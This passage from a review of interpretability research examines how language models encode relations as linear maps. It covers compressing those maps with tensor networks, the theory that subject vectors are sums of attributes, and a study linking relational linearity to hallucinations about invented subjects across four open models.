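The swapping results seem to fit Christ and colleagues' conclusion that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of", rather than particular relations. To study this, they expanded the dataset to 79 relations, many of which overlap by design.

The new relations did not always group by meaning. Christ and colleagues expected all the gender relations to form one group, but the maps for the names of actors, athletes and scientists formed a separate group from those for occupations and degrees. The age relations had nothing in common. Another group formed around relations where the map only has to copy part of its input, such as the relation between a theorem and the mathematician it is named after. If the maps extract properties, they do so only for certain kinds of subject, and some of their shared success comes from copying.

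The conclusion is also too strong for capitals and largest cities. A map that extracted only "city of this country" would give the same city for both relations. In the experiment with 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, each LRE gave the right city for 12. So these two LREs distinguish the relations, mainly through their constants. Some of the difference may come from Christ and colleagues' use of trained maps.

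#### Compressing the maps

If relations share structure, it should be possible to store their maps together in less space. In GPT-J, the 47 matrices have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, which builds every matrix from shared parts. In its simplest form, without the constant term,

W_R = P_o(c₁T₁ + … + c_mT_m)P_s.

P_s reduces the subject representation to a few coordinates, the small matrices T₁ to T_m act on those coordinates, and P_o maps the result back to the full hidden state. Only the weights c₁ to c_m differ between relations, and the network computes them from an embedding of the relation's name or description. With 50 coordinates on each side and four small matrices, the network has about 436,000 parameters.

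Networks with fewer than a million parameters fitted the 47 relations better than separately trained low-rank maps and better than LREs built from eight examples. This comparison seems to use facts the networks were trained on, so some of the success may be memorisation. On new subjects in the larger dataset, the compressed maps were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. They beat that guess on 49 of the 79 relations and tied on eight.

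Christ and colleagues also held out whole relations and asked the network to produce a map from the relation's embedding alone. For ordinary relations, this worked only if the training set contained a very similar relation. For held-out additions and subtractions such as "plus 6", accuracy was 96%. Replacing the relation embeddings with random vectors sharply reduced accuracy on new examples. A network can interpolate between arithmetic relations because, unlike "capital of" and "father of", they form a regular series, as in Paccanaro and Hinton's rotations.

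### Facts as sums of attributes

To explain why one subject term could serve many relations, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that a subject's vector is a superposition, or sum, of vectors for all its attributes, and that the rest of the model selects the one that fits the relation.

Suppose the first two coordinates encode the instrument, with (1, 0) for trumpet and (0, 1) for guitar, and the next two encode the country of birth, with (1, 0) for the United States and (0, 1) for Britain. Miles Davis is (1, 0, 1, 0) and Cat Stevens is (0, 1, 0, 1). For a prompt about the instrument, an MLP can subtract 1 from the last two coordinates and set all negative values to zero. This leaves (1, 0, 0, 0) for Davis and (0, 1, 0, 0) for Stevens. For these vectors, the operation gives the same result as a matrix that keeps the first two coordinates. The model's computation is therefore linear once the relation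 is fixed, even though it is non-linear overall.

They prove that a one-layer transformer can store R relations about N subjects in this way using vectors of 6R log N + 1 dimensions. In a rival account, the model stores the facts in its weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the capacity of such memories grows in proportion to their number of parameters.

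Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on random facts, and the models behaved largely as the superposition theory predicts. With trainable subject vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise 16 relations, compared with 512 when the vectors stayed at their random starting values. The researchers then froze a trained model, replaced every fact with a new random one, and calculated subject vectors to encode the new facts. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly, so it had evidently learned to select attributes rather than only look up particular facts.

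When the vectors had too few dimensions, 78–84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. At a similar accuracy, a model with fixed random vectors made this kind of error only 39% of the time. The LRE that named Paris as the capital of Morocco also gave an answer associated with the right subject, but nobody has tested whether pretrained models make errors for the same reason.

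These experiments weaken the explanation that fathers and CEOs score low because they have many unique answers. Every relation in the experiments had 4,096 different answers, one per subject, yet linear readouts still worked almost perfectly. The theory doesn't explain why capitals and fathers differ in OLMo, because every random fact was equally common and unrelated to the others. A natural extension is that a model with limited space uses more of it for common facts, which would connect superposition to salience and frequency.

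### Linearity and hallucination

If a map can produce a plausible instrument for any musician, it might also produce one for a musician who doesn't exist. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), using 15 relations and 200 invented subjects for each. They asked, for example, which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. They counted any specific answer as a hallucination, since the model should say it doesn't know.

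They measured linearity on real subjects with a trained map instead of an LRE. Using three-quarters of each relation's pairs, they fitted a ridge regression from the subject's state to the late-layer state of the object's own words. On the remaining pairs, they calculated

Δcos = mean of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)],

where o is the state of the object's words and Δcos measures how much closer in direction the map brings the subject to the object.

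All four models hallucinated more on the more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The main prompt included an instruction to answer with a short phrase, which may have made "I don't know" answers less likely. The table compares results with this prompt to results with no system prompt.

| Model | Hallucination rate, main prompt | Correlation | Hallucination rate, no system prompt | Correlation |
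|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 0.66 | 38% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 0.58 | 0.1% | −0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 0.84 | 27% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 0.60 | 27% | 0.66 |

The correlation persists wherever there are enough hallucinations to measure it. When the prompt told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, hallucinations almost disappeared. The wording of the prompt therefore affects the overall hallucination rate much more than the linearity of the relation does.

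When the models answered questions about real subjects incorrectly, their answers were more often of the right type for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. For example, they might name a real but incorrect country for a landmark, while for parents and CEOs they often invented a person. When they gave an answer, the models were also right more often on the more linear relations.

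The size of the answer set could explain much of this, since a continent is easier to guess than a CEO. Lu and colleagues controlled for several measures of answer variety, and linearity usually still predicted hallucination. But with the strictest single control, the effective number of answers, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.09). They also treated 60 combinations of model and relation as separate data points, although there are only 15 relations.

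Δcos may also depend more on the constant than on the matrix. The star-to-constellation relation has a Δcos of 0.92, although its LRE faithfulness in OLMo is only 0.47. If the states for all constellation names point in similar directions, adding one constant vector will bring every star's state closer to that of its constellation without identifying the constellation. Lu and colleagues tried a map with only a constant, s + b, and its linearity score predicted hallucination about as well, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.81.

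That fits the result of the swapping experiment in OLMo, where the constant makes answers of the right kind more likely and the subject term determines which of them the model gives. A model has no stored fact about an invented subject, so if its constant and subject term have similar roles, it would produce a typical answer. Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so this mechanism is untested. One could test it by removing the direction of the constant from the model's late-layer states and checking whether the model then refuses more questions about invented subjects.
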